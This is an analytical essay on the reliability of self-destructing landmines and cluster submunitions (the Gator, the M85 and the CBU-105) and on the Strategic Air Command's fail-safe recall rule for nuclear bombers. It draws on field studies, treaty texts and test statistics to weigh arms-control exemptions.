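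These figures do not give the true failure rate, because nobody knows how many of the mines fell in the contractor's sector, and GAO had no counts for the other six sectors or for Iraq. If the contractor's count and the services' total were both right, at least 1.7 percent of the mines would have been left on the ground, or at least 0.9 percent counting only the Gators. That is compatible with the Army manual's 2 to 5 percent, although the manual's figure may measure something slightly different.

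### Trouble for their own side

Short-lived mines appeal to militaries because they close ground only temporarily. According to a guide on the FAS website, once the mines have destroyed themselves, a commander can move troops through an area that was closed to both sides.

In 1991 this often didn't work, mainly because ground units lacked information about the minefields; the mechanism had little to do with it. The Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, according to an Army report quoted by GAO, and ground units drove through minefields they hadn't known were there. A Pentagon fact sheet described the locations and timer settings as "next to impossible to obtain and pass to ground component commanders".

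A self-destruct timer is of little use to troops who don't know when it started or how long it was set for, because they have to assume the longest setting. American bomb-disposal experts wait 22 days before approaching leftover Gator mines, the 15-day maximum plus a margin of about half. A minefield meant to last four hours can therefore close an area for three weeks if nobody recorded the setting. *Amended Protocol II* now requires forces that use scattered mines to record the location, the date and the self-destruct time.

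Some American commanders were reluctant to use mines where their own troops might later have to cross. After the war, military reports recommended a mine that soldiers could switch off and on by remote control, so they could open a lane when they needed one. This would solve the commanders' problem, but an enemy could jam the radio link, while the existing self-destruct timer is not vulnerable to jamming.

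It is unclear how many American casualties the American mines caused. Landmines caused 81 of the 1,364 American casualties in the war. The services attributed 35 to Iraqi mines, 46 to mines of unknown type, and none to American mines. GAO thought American mines might have caused some of the casualties with unknown or confused causes, since the records often used the words for mines and other munitions interchangeably. The Department of Defense replied that there was no evidence of this, which was true, but records this imprecise were unlikely to contain such evidence. Unexploded cluster submunitions were a far more common obstacle than the mines.

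The mines' effect on Iraq is just as unclear. Aircraft dropped Gators around suspected Scud missile launch sites, to restrict the missile trucks, and on the flanks of American units. The services could not give GAO evidence of a single Iraqi casualty, damaged vehicle or blocked movement. That doesn't prove the mines were useless, because a minefield can work by deterring the enemy from entering it, which leaves no wreckage. But nobody can say what military benefit the US gained in return for the leftover mines.

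### Should a timer earn an exemption?

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers. The United States never joined, and for much of the time since it has argued that long-lived mines are the problem and that short-lived ones should be treated differently.

Some rough arithmetic favours the American position. Suppose that an army scatters 10,000 mines with four-hour timers, and count one mine active for one hour as a mine-hour. If all the timers work, the field adds up to 40,000 mine-hours of danger. If 1 percent of them fail and those mines stay active for the full 120 days, they add another 288,000. The same number of mines with no timers, active for 20 years, would produce about 1.75 billion mine-hours, more than 5,000 times as many. The timer is clearly worth having even if it is much less reliable than the Pentagon claimed. (With such a short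 setting, though, most of the danger comes from the mines that fail, so improving the mechanism matters more than shortening the timer.)

The clearance of Kuwait supports the same conclusion. The contractor that found 1,977 American scatterable mines reported destroying about 350,000 landmines of all kinds, although some of the Iraqi ones may have come from ammunition stores rather than minefields.

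There are still good reasons for a complete ban. A timer does not protect a farmer who walks into the field before it runs out, and the mines explode without warning when they self-destruct. Aircraft can scatter so many of these mines that even a low failure rate leaves many behind. An exemption for self-destructing mines would also be very hard to police. An inspector can see whether a country has anti-personnel mines in its stores, but not whether 1 percent or 10 percent of their timers will fail after a hard landing on sand. In 1991, even the country that made the mines could not explain why so many were left.

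The American case is convincing on how much harm each mine does, but it gives little reason to trust the stated failure rate. The ban also oddly covers an anti-personnel mine that lasts four hours but not an antitank mine that lasts for decades. American bombs that mix both types make this more awkward, because a country that joined the ban would have to remove the anti-personnel mines but could keep the rest.

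US policy on self-destructing mines has changed several times. A 1996 presidential directive restricted only mines without self-destruction. A 1998 directive required the Pentagon to find alternatives so that the United States could stop using all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones, outside Korea by 2003. In 2002 the Pentagon told GAO that it would miss that date. The policy President Biden announced in 2022 also did not exempt self-destructing anti-personnel mines, according to The Monitor's *United States*, a country profile from the campaign against landmines. The Pentagon has long argued that it needs the mines to defend South Korea, but retired officers who had commanded forces there considered them of little or no military value.

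*Heinous Weapons*, from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports that Biden moved in 2024 to allow the use of American anti-personnel mines in Ukraine, and that in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo permitting American forces to use them in any conflict zone. The site clearly opposes the change.

### Ukraine and Russia's neighbours

The transfer to Ukraine complicated the dispute because Ukraine had joined the Ottawa Convention, which makes no exception for mines that stop working when their batteries run out. Russia has never joined. It has scattered several types of mine in Ukraine, including the POM-3, which detects footsteps through the ground and has a self-destruct timer. Russian forces have also used many mines without timers.

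A POM-3 whose timer has failed is especially hard to clear because its sensor is designed to detect people approaching on foot, including deminers. The method used in Kuwait, where experts found each leftover mine on foot and destroyed it, could be fatal. Because more sophisticated sensors make this kind of clearance more dangerous, people nearby depend more on the mine's battery running out.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Ottawa Convention over the winter of 2025–26 but remain bound by *Amended Protocol II*. They may now scatter anti-personnel mines that meet the 10 percent and 1 in 1,000 standards, or lay mines without timers inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. A country that wants a permanent border barrier may well prefer the fenced minefield, because a timer that expires after 15 days would defeat the purpose.

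### Gator mines near Shiraz

In late March 2026, about a month into the American and Israeli war with Iran, images appeared to show Gator antitank mines in Kafari, a village near the southern city of Shiraz. Three weapons experts identified the mines for Bellingcat, an investigative group that uses public images, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Gator mines. CBS News could not verify the images, and the American military command declined to comment.

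The New York Times confirmed where the mines were but not who had laid them or when, according to Rambler's *Запрещенное оружие*, a Russian summary of the newspaper's report. Bellingcat located at least three of them about two kilometres from the entrance to a reported underground missile base, where mines might have stopped mobile launchers from entering or leaving. 45eNord.ca's *Les États-Unis lâchent-ils des mines pour arrêter les lanceurs de missiles iraniens* (2026) says Iran could in principle have planted real mines or copies as propaganda, but considers it unlikely that Iran had access to real ones. American use is the most probable explanation, but nobody has proved it.

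The images showed no anti-personnel mines, but the bombs may still have contained some. An Air Force Gator carries 72 antitank and 22 anti-personnel mines, so five mines photographed at random from one would all be antitank about one time in four.

Iranian state media reported several deaths and told people not to touch the devices. One man reportedly died after picking up a mine that had landed near his car. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned in a CBS News report that the self-destruct feature was itself dangerous, because a mine could explode hours or days later beside someone unaware of it. The villagers could not know whether the timers were set for 4 hours or 15 days. American disposal experts would have waited 22 days before approaching, but these mines were lying in streets and back yards.

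## Cluster submunitions in Lebanon and Yemen

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Unlike scattered mines, which are set off by a victim, most bomblets are meant to explode on landing, so those left on the ground have failed. By 2007 some governments wanted a planned treaty to exempt bomblets that had a self-destruct mechanism or that failed less than 1 percent of the time. That limit was a tenth of the failure rate that the rules allow for self-destructing landmines. Their best example was the Israeli M85. States and manufacturers claimed that fewer than 1 percent of M85s failed, but investigators in southern Lebanon found a rate of around 10 percent.

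The main evidence comes from *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a joint study by the mine and bomb clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) and the British bomb-disposal consultancy C King Associates.

### Two fuzes and one arming sequence

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 because similar American bomblets left so many duds. Each M85 weighs 292 grams, and a 155 mm artillery shell holds 49.

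The bomblet has to be inert in the gun and live when it lands, and the shell's spin provides most of the force that arms it. A time fuze opens the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and a small charge pushes the bomblets out of the back. The spin throws a locking pin outwards, which frees one of the two catches on a small slide. A ribbon unfurls in the airstream and unscrews the striker, whose tip was the second catch. The spin then moves the slide across until the detonator sits beneath the striker, which arms the bomblet.

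When the submunition lands, the striker should drop onto the detonator and set off the main charge. If it does not, a pyrotechnic delay, a slow-burning composition inside the slide, should set off the detonator instead. A firing pin lights the delay as the slide moves across, and it burns for 15 seconds, normally ending five to seven seconds after landing.

The two fuzes share the detonator, so a bad detonator disables both. They also share the arming sequence, so neither can work if the ribbon tears off or the slide jams. King and colleagues count at least 20 possible causes of failure before either fuze is ready. There is a good reason to share the arming sequence, since a self-destruct fuze that could start without it might also start in an ammunition truck. But it means the back-up can't destroy bomblets that fail to arm. If 50 bomblets out of 1,000 fail to arm and another 50 arm but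 don't explode on impact, a perfect back-up would destroy only the second 50.

### Counting the duds in southern Lebanon

Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006, but did not publish how many or where. The investigators therefore worked out the number of bomblets from the empty casings and base elements that the shells left behind. Each shell of this type had carried 49 bomblets. The investigators confirmed 19 places where M85s had fallen and studied six in detail. At four of those six, a specially trained team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil.

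Three sites gave firm results:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site near Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Second site near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three sites together had 42 duds out of 392 bomblets, or 10.7 percent. The method was cautious in that it left out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low. Including them would raise the rate at Bafliyah to 25 percent.

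The choice of sites, by contrast, biases the estimated failure rate upward, because clearance teams reported only strikes where they had found unexploded bomblets. At another site, a clearance group estimated a rate of only 1.5 to 3 percent, though it expected a fuller search to find more. King and colleagues do not present 10 percent as an average for the whole war. Still, site selection is very unlikely to reconcile the findings with the claimed rate of 1 percent. If each bomblet independently had a 1 percent chance of failing, about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. Failures probably cluster to some extent, because bomblets in the same shell share its age and spin, but all three sites were far above the claimed rate.

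Many of the duds were visibly damaged. Bomblets are stacked with the fuze of one inside the hollow base of the next. As the spin throws them out, one can lever against its neighbour and crimp the slot in which the slide moves. Other bomblets had lost their ribbons, collided in flight or been hit by fragments from a neighbour that exploded early. But about half of the duds had armed, which means that both fuzes had failed. In some of these, the delay had started burning but had not set off the bomblet.

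In April 2007 a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 in her garden.

An earlier warning came from southern Iraq in 2003, when British forces fired 102,802 M85s on the assumption that 0.74 percent would fail. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert there remembered two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four, which implies a failure rate of 4 to 8 percent, though this is based on one man's memory rather than a survey. King and colleagues also cite a Human Rights Watch finding that the promised reliability had "lulled" the British into using the weapon less carefully. UNIDIR feared this kind of effect from extra safeguards.

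### Why the tests looked better

In 2006 the Norwegian military fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85 bomblets at a flat field of sand and gravel, leaving 104 duds, or 1.11 percent. The impact fuzes worked so well on this hard surface that the test provided little evidence about the back-up self-destruct fuzes. Only 35 bomblets armed but failed to explode on impact, and the self-destruct fuzes detonated 26 of them, about three in four. Without self-destruction, the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent.

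Soft ground and vegetation, the usual explanation for worse results in combat, can explain only part of the tenfold gap. Mud or snow can cushion the landing so that the striker doesn't fire, and a ribbon can catch on a branch and leave an armed bomblet hanging. But the ground in southern Lebanon was mostly hard and lightly vegetated, the weather was good, and the gun crews were professionals under little pressure. King and colleagues expect worse results in harsher conditions.

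Spin is a more plausible explanation for the failures in Lebanon. A larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more force on the bomblets as they leave it. In Norway, the failure rate was 0.92 percent with a smaller charge and 1.47 percent with a larger one. Failures increased above about 160 revolutions per second, and one type of high charge available to the Israeli guns would have produced 185 to 195. Nobody has published which charge the crews used.

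The shell's angle of descent should make no difference, because it does not change these forces and the ribbon then turns each bomblet nose-down. The height at which the shell opens can matter, because bomblets released below about 200 metres hit the ground faster and at more of a slant, and may not have time to arm. The shell can open too low if a tired crew sets the fuze wrongly or if there is a small map error on a steep hillside, both of which test crews have time to check.

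The M85s found in Lebanon were made in 1990 and were 16 years old, while those in the Norwegian test were eight or nine. King and colleagues doubt that age mattered much, but their figures suggest that it might have. Armed duds made up about 5 percent of the bomblets in Lebanon and 0.1 percent in Norway, a fiftyfold difference, whereas the rate of unarmed duds was only about five times higher in Lebanon. Extra spin mainly damages bomblets before they arm, so it probably doesn't explain the larger rise in armed duds. If the back-up fuze had worked three times in four, as in Norway, the impact fuze would have had to fail on about one bomblet in five to leave so many armed duds. Faulty or aged explosive components, which can disable both fuzes, seem more likely. The samples are small and came from different production batches, so this explanation is tentative.

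Some of the gap between claims and experience comes from how people count duds. Some manufacturers and governments count only armed duds, which they call "hazardous". By that measure, the Norwegian result falls from 1.11 percent to 0.1 percent, although 104 unexploded bomblets were left on the gravel either way. Israel Military Industries claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent.

FFI tested whether the unarmed duds were harmless. It put 93 of them in cement mixers for up to half an hour each, to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 exploded, though the researchers had expected none to. In another experiment, one light hammer blow was enough to arm an inert M85. An interrupted arming sequence can therefore resume when somebody picks up the dud, so a count that leaves out unarmed duds understates the danger.

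### How many trials prove 1 percent?

Even a perfectly realistic test has to be large. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 percent and the failures are independent. The chance that *n* bomblets in a row all work is 0.99ⁿ. The usual standard of proof, 95 percent confidence, requires this chance to be no more than 5 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. (A handy approximation is three divided by the failure rate.) Any failure during the test raises the number:

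| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

The Norwegian result with the smaller charge was 58 duds out of 6,272, or 0.92 percent, which is within the 1 percent limit. This doesn't prove that the true failure rate is below 1 percent, because a weapon with a true rate of exactly 1 percent would do that well or better about three times in ten.

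A back-up mechanism is harder still to test, because it is tested only when the main one fails. The Norwegians fired 9,408 bomblets to get 35 trials of the self-destruct fuze. At that ratio, 299 trials would take about 80,000 bomblets, unless the testers disabled the impact fuzes. Trials on gravel would also establish the failure rate only for gravel, however many were run.

### The CBU-105 in Yemen

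The CBU-105, an American bomb made by Textron, uses much more advanced submunitions. It releases ten canisters on parachutes, and each canister throws out four warheads called skeets. A skeet searches for an armoured vehicle and, if it detects one, explodes overhead, driving a jet of metal down through the roof. A skeet that finds no vehicle is meant to destroy itself, and an electronic self-deactivation feature should disable any that remain. The skeet is an autonomous weapon because the aircrew chooses only the area and the skeet selects the vehicle. Like a loitering munition, it can search for targets, but only during its brief fall.

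In an information sheet quoted by Truthout, Textron promised that the bomb had two redundant self-destruct modes and a timed deactivation, "leaving a clean battlefield". The US government claimed a failure rate below 1 percent and sold the bomb to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 2015 a Saudi-led coalition went to war against the Houthi movement in Yemen.

Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least six attacks with CBU-105s in Yemen and found evidence in three of them of canisters with skeets still attached. After an attack on a cement factory's quarry in Amran in February 2016, workers photographed one canister with all four skeets and two others with two each. Another unexploded skeet lay on the ground. Skeets cannot search for targets until they leave the canister, and the self-destruct feature had evidently not destroyed the ones still attached. As with the M85, a fault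 early in the sequence had prevented the later safeguards from working.

At a fort near Sanaa, a guard told Human Rights Watch that he had seen at least 20 unexploded skeets a week after an attack in May 2015. A photographer later counted at least 11 canisters, which must have come from at least two bombs. Two bombs carry 80 skeets, so if only two were dropped, at least a quarter of the skeets failed. For 20 duds to be consistent with a 1 percent failure rate, the coalition would have had to drop 50 of these bombs on one compound, at about $360,000 each. An obvious weakness of this evidence is that the guard belonged to a force linked to former president Ali Abdullah Saleh, a Houthi ally, and the photographs came through a politician in Saleh's party.

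These cases make the claimed failure rate hard to believe, especially since Human Rights Watch says that multiple failures occurred when American forces used the weapon on a small scale in Iraq in 2003. They do not give a failure rate for the war, because nobody outside the coalition knows how many CBU-105s it dropped, and attacks that leave duds are more likely to attract investigators.

Human Rights Watch found no sign of damaged armoured vehicles at any of the Yemeni sites. If there were none to hit, nearly all the skeets depended on self-destruction, a far harder test than the M85's self-destruct mechanism faced in Norway. Saudi Arabia admitted using the weapon once, in April 2015, and said it had targeted vehicles.

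Self-destruction could also injure people when it worked. In December 2015, wind carried parachutes from an attack on a port in Hodaida towards a fishing village. The submunitions wounded a 15-year-old boy, a four-year-old girl and the girl's mother, whose lower leg doctors had to amputate. Another villager told Human Rights Watch that an object broke through his wall, landed about five metres away and exploded roughly a minute later. If the object was a skeet, its self-destruct mechanism may have worked correctly inside an occupied house.

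This weapon is expensive to test properly. Eight bombs contain enough skeets for 299 trials and cost about $2.9 million. But the Yemeni photographs suggest that all the skeets in a canister can fail together, in which case each canister should count as one trial. The test would then take 30 bombs and cost nearly $11 million, and the weapon would pass only if every canister worked.

### Five conditions for an exemption

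The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. Britain had proposed allowing bomblets with a fail-safe mechanism, and Germany, in separate United Nations talks, had proposed a limit of 1 percent on "dangerous" duds. The Convention adopted neither idea and sets no failure rate. Instead, Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that has all five of the following characteristics:

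| Condition | Likely effect | The M85 and its shell |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Limits the number of duds per munition | 49 |
| Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg | Makes duds easier to find and harder for a child to carry off | 0.29 kg |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Reduces the effect on the surrounding area | No target sensor |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Destroys submunitions that do not explode as intended | Pyrotechnic mechanism |
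| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Disables a dud when a part such as the battery runs out | None |

The M85 meets none of the conditions. The CBU-105 has the sensors and both electronic features, but it carries 40 skeets, and the limit is nine submunitions. It would exceed that limit even if its ten canisters were counted instead. Human Rights Watch therefore regards the CBU-105 as banned. A shell with two heavy, target-seeking submunitions could qualify.

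Critics of the exemption can point to Yemen, where submunitions with both electronic safeguards were still left on the ground. The treaty defines a self-destruction mechanism as one that "secures the destruction" of the munition, but it prescribes no test and no acceptable number of failures. It also requires the submunition to detect a single target object, but not to distinguish a tank from a tractor. The ordinary laws of war still forbid attacks on civilians, but that does not make the sensor better at distinguishing targets.

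The best argument for the exemption is that it caps the number of submunitions. If 10 percent of them fail, a shell with nine leaves about one dud on average, and an M85 shell leaves about five. An inspector can also open a shell, count the submunitions and weigh one, which is far easier than establishing a failure rate. King and colleagues did not examine whether self-destruction might be adequate as one element of a weapon with a few large, target-seeking submunitions, so their results don't settle whether the exemption is sound. Not all opponents of cluster munitions distrust this technology. Norwegian People's Aid, which re-released *M85* in September 2025, lists sensor-fuzed weapons among the alternatives. In 2007, FFI argued that such warheads were very expensive, but that combining them with ordinary high-explosive shells was clearly better than using cluster weapons against armour.

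The exemption looks sounder than a 1 percent limit on the failure rate would have been, mainly because its cap on the number of submunitions still limits the harm when the electronics fail.

### From a 1 percent rule to new purchases

The United States has not joined the Convention, but it set a limit on the failure rate of cluster munitions. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered American forces to stop using, from 2019, cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. The limit applied to exports much sooner, and buyers had to promise not to use the weapons where civilians were known to be present. The Monitor reports that the CBU-105 was the only type the United States claimed could meet the standard.

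Like the landmine standard, the export rule counted only submunitions that had armed, so a seller could argue that skeets stuck in their canister fell outside it. Human Rights Watch treated them as failures. In 2016 the United States suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, and Textron announced that it would stop making the CBU-105.

The deadline for American forces never took effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* (2017) quotes a memorandum of 30 November 2017 in which Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan said the military would keep its existing stocks until it had replacements. He set no new deadline, and in extreme situations commanders could use weapons that exceeded the 1 percent limit. According to The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know About the US Military’s New Cluster Munition Policy*, the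 memorandum also accepted weapons above the limit if they had a system to disarm or destroy themselves within 15 minutes. On that description the M85 would qualify even though its back-up sometimes fails, because the back-up acts within 15 seconds when it works.

From 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells from its older stocks. The M85 study gives some reason to worry about them, because older American bomblets without self-destruct fuzes failed significantly more often than the M85 in Lebanon. It could not establish how much of the difference was due to the self-destruct fuze rather than to age, storage or workmanship.

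The American military is also buying a new cluster shell, the XM1208. It began as the Israeli M999, which Israel Military Industries promised would cause less collateral damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Elbit, which took over the manufacturer in 2018, cancelled the shell after investors in countries that had signed the Convention objected. Tomer, a new state-owned company, then took it up. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), two members of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the defence secretary about a reported purchase worth $210 million, under a contract that allows up to $829.1 million. The shell carries nine submunitions, just within the Convention's limit, but it would still need to meet the other four conditions. At a 10 percent failure rate, each shell would leave roughly a fifth as many duds as an M85 shell, but firing five times as many shells would cancel out that reduction.

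Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention, arguing that better safety and self-destruct mechanisms had reduced the humanitarian problem. Norwegian People's Aid disagrees, saying that no new cluster munition changes the conclusions of the M85 study. It is a campaigning organisation, but it has cleared submunitions in more than 20 countries. Supporters of the new weapons would need their own combat evidence to rebut its claim.

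Its other argument holds whichever failure rate is right. An American ATACMS missile can carry either one large warhead or 950 submunitions. At a 10 percent failure rate, 500 missiles with single warheads leave 50 duds, and 500 with submunitions leave 47,500. The comparison is a little unfair, because one cluster missile may replace several single-warhead missiles against troops or vehicles spread over a wide area, but it would have to replace 950 for the number of duds to be equal.

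## The recall of nuclear bombers on airborne alert

In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers, adopted a rule for bombers that took off on a warning of attack. Each crew flew towards its target as far as a set point outside Soviet territory, then turned back unless it had received an authenticated order to go on. The Air Force first called this procedure "fail-safe" and later "positive control". These bombers had crews and so were not autonomous weapons, but SAC, like the designer of a munition's lost-link rule, had to decide in advance what they should do if they received no radio message.

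Unlike a munition in flight, the bomber had a tolerable safe state. It could fly home and land with its bombs unarmed, as long as it turned back with enough fuel.

### From the alarm to the turning point

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. Such missiles could destroy bombers on the ground, so SAC set out to get its bombers airborne within 15 minutes of a warning instead of two hours, according to *Fail Safe*, an April 1958 article in Time. The article traced the name "fail safe" to the engineering principle, citing the dead man's throttle on American trains, which stops the train if the driver's hand or foot comes off it.

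Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes a procedure that begins when a warning radar shows objects that nobody can identify. From an underground post near Omaha, the commander of Strategic Air Command (SAC) orders one of scores of prepared war plans, and crews take off from any or all of some 70 bases without knowing whether the alert is a test. SAC expects to learn that the alarm is false and recall the crews long before they reach their turning points. A crew that reaches its turning point without further orders turns back.

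If an order to proceed arrives, the crew checks it with its base, checks the message and the frequency in case the order is a decoy, and waits for a confirming order. Normally only the President can authorise the attack. The crew may not arm its bombs until it has passed the turning point.

The Air Force wanted this rule partly so that it could launch sooner. In March 1958 its chief of staff complained to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that early warning was marginal, decisions were slow and nobody had authority to launch the alert force. In his top-secret paper, since published by the State Department as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, he predicted that future radars would show false targets. Nobody would want to launch missiles in response, because they cannot be recalled, but bombers could take off "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". On 1 March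 he had already instructed SAC to launch its alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

The safeguard therefore made the Air Force willing to launch on weaker evidence.

### Silence as stop and silence as go

SAC could have chosen the opposite rule, under which bombers attack unless they receive an order to return. The two rules give the same result whenever the radio works:

| Situation | Silence means return | Silence means attack |
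|---|---|---|
| False alarm, radio works | Bombers return | Bombers return |
| False alarm, radio fails | Bombers return | Bombers attack |
| Real war, radio works | Bombers attack | Bombers attack |
| Real war, radio fails | Bombers return | Bombers attack |

If the radio failed, SAC's rule could make bombers turn back needlessly in a real war, while the opposite rule could start a nuclear war by accident. False alarms were routine and a Soviet attack never came, so under SAC's rule a radio failure would do harm in the much rarer case, a real attack.

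In the Air Force's own tests, the order to proceed reached 95 percent of the aircraft tested, according to the chief of staff's memorandum. If SAC sent 100 bombers to war at that rate, about five would miss the order and turn back needlessly. If silence meant attack instead, and the order to return reached 95 percent of the bombers in a false alarm, about five would carry on to the Soviet Union with hydrogen bombs.

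Better radios would not easily have rescued the opposite rule. If each of 100 bombers has a 99.9 percent chance of receiving the order to return, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them receive it is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

If bombers were to attack unless recalled, at least one would go on in nearly one false alarm in ten, and the chance of an accidental attack over ten such alarms would be about 63 percent. That rule requires a link that reaches every bomber in every false alarm, whereas SAC's rule requires a link that delivers one order to most of the force in a real war.

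General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the public that the procedure was foolproof. The test result is consistent with his claim if "foolproof" means that a bomber that receives no message returns home.

In September 1958 SAC began a three-month trial called Head Start, in which B-52s from Loring air base in Maine were in the air at all times with nuclear weapons aboard. This airborne alert was meant to keep part of the force out of reach of a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the bombers flew over Canada and Greenland, refuelling on the way, and kept to their route unless they received a "go-code". SAC sent them frequent routine messages that required no answer. A message with the prefix "no test" would have committed the crew to combat.

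Regular messages of this kind let a crew tell whether headquarters has sent no order or the receiver is broken. If the receiver seems broken, the crew can try another frequency before it reaches the turning point. Unless crews reply, however, headquarters can't tell which of them have heard an order.

### Who gains from jamming?

Under SAC's rule, an enemy about to attack the United States would have had a strong reason to jam the order to proceed. If the jamming worked, the bombers would have flown home, possibly to bases that had been destroyed. Under the opposite rule, the bombers would have attacked Soviet cities unless ordered to return, so the Soviet Union would have wanted that order to get through. A force that follows this rule is very hard to neutralise by jamming, but a solar storm or a broken transmitter could start a war by blocking the order to return.

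SAC could accept the risk that an enemy would block the order to attack because its bombs were so destructive. If the order had failed to reach 80 of 100 bombers, the other 20 would still have been on the way, each with enough explosive power to destroy a city. The turning points also lay outside Soviet territory, so Soviet jammers were not much closer to the bombers' receivers than SAC's transmitters were. SAC could repeat the order during the hours before the bombers arrived, and the jammers would have had to block it every time.

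However, the test figure of 95 percent is weak evidence of performance under attack. In peacetime, a single crew may miss a message by chance, but in a war, jamming or the destruction of SAC's transmitters could cut off most of the force at once, which would be a common-cause failure.

An enemy might also have sent the bombers home by spoofing a recall. The checks on the order to proceed guarded against a false order to attack, but a recall needs authentication too, even though each extra check adds another way for a genuine message to fail.

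Once a crew had accepted the order to proceed and passed its turning point, it would attack unless it was recalled. Time reported that SAC could still reverse the order until the bombs fell, but this was true only if the recall reached aircraft deep inside hostile territory despite any jamming by the defenders. The procedure therefore protected well against a mistaken order to take off, which was cancelled if no further order came. To stop a mistaken order to attack, someone had to notice the error and then get through to every crew. In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), a technical fault sends American bombers the order to attack and the attempts to recall them fail.

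### The complaint at the Security Council

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to stop American flights carrying nuclear weapons towards Soviet frontiers. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that American generals might recall their bombers too late. He also warned that Soviet bombers might take off in response to American ones, and that if the two fleets met over the Arctic, each might conclude that a real attack had begun. The recall rule did nothing to reduce this second danger.

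The Soviet draft resolution asked the United States to refrain from such flights. The delegation withdrew it after the first day's debate on 21 April and resubmitted it a week later with an added call for a summit. The United States proposed international inspection of the Arctic against surprise attack. According to the UN Security Council's *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General* (1958), the inspection zone would have covered the area north of the Arctic Circle, with some exceptions and additions.

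The Council voted on 2 May. Ten members supported the American proposal, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet resolution lost by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. The UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records that the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, accused Moscow of trying to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". The Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, replied that inspection would not remove the threat and that the American proposal was propaganda.

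The Soviet campaign was certainly also propaganda. In the two weeks after Gromyko's protest, Moscow broadcast 249 commentaries on the flights, but only 15 were for listeners at home. These figures come from *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, an American government agency that monitored foreign radio.

Gromyko's point about misreading was still sound. President Eisenhower had privately made a similar one shortly before, while discussing a Soviet complaint about an overflight. His military advisers had urged him to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be moving towards the United States. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he thought the Soviets might take the same attitude and misread an American overflight as the start of a nuclear war.

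Time reported that no SAC bomber had ever reached its turning point in an emergency launch set off by unidentified radar signals. However, a Soviet radar operator could not see the crews' orders, so a false alarm would have looked the same as an attack until the bombers turned. Arctic inspection might have revealed a large force gathering, but not whether the crews meant to turn back. The chief of staff was therefore wrong to claim that a launch carried not "the slightest risk", even if every American crew followed the rule.

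### Four minutes in November 1961

The United States built a radar station at Thule, in north-western Greenland, to watch for missiles coming over the Arctic. The station was part of a network meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning before impact, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS*. In 1960 the Thule radar picked up echoes from the moon and generated a false warning, according to the National Security Archive.

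In November 1961 SAC's headquarters lost contact with Thule. Officers tried to check with Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too. According to a press account, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, either an attack was under way or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. Crews moved their bombers onto the runways. The connections came back after just over four minutes.

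SAC had thought a total failure practically impossible because it believed the lines were independent. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes the failure to a telephone company's switch in Colorado, while a popular retelling in Mental Floss attributes it to an overheated motor at a relay station there. In both accounts, the supposedly separate lines passed through one place.

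The German foundation's account probably overstates the danger when it adds that only direct contact from an American bomber crew to one of the warning stations prevented a response. The bombers had not taken off, and if they had, they would still have needed an order to proceed.

The recall rule gave commanders time to find out that a warning was false, but did not guarantee that they would. If a convincing false warning had lasted until the bombers reached their turning points, the President might have sent an authentic order to attack.

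### Palomares and Thule

The recall rule also did nothing to prevent crashes, and airborne alert made them more likely because it kept more bombers in the air. Suppose that 12 bombers are always flying and that one crashes every 100,000 flying hours. Twelve bombers fly about 105,000 hours a year, so about one a year crashes with nuclear weapons aboard, even if nobody ever gives a mistaken order. (The figures are only illustrative.)

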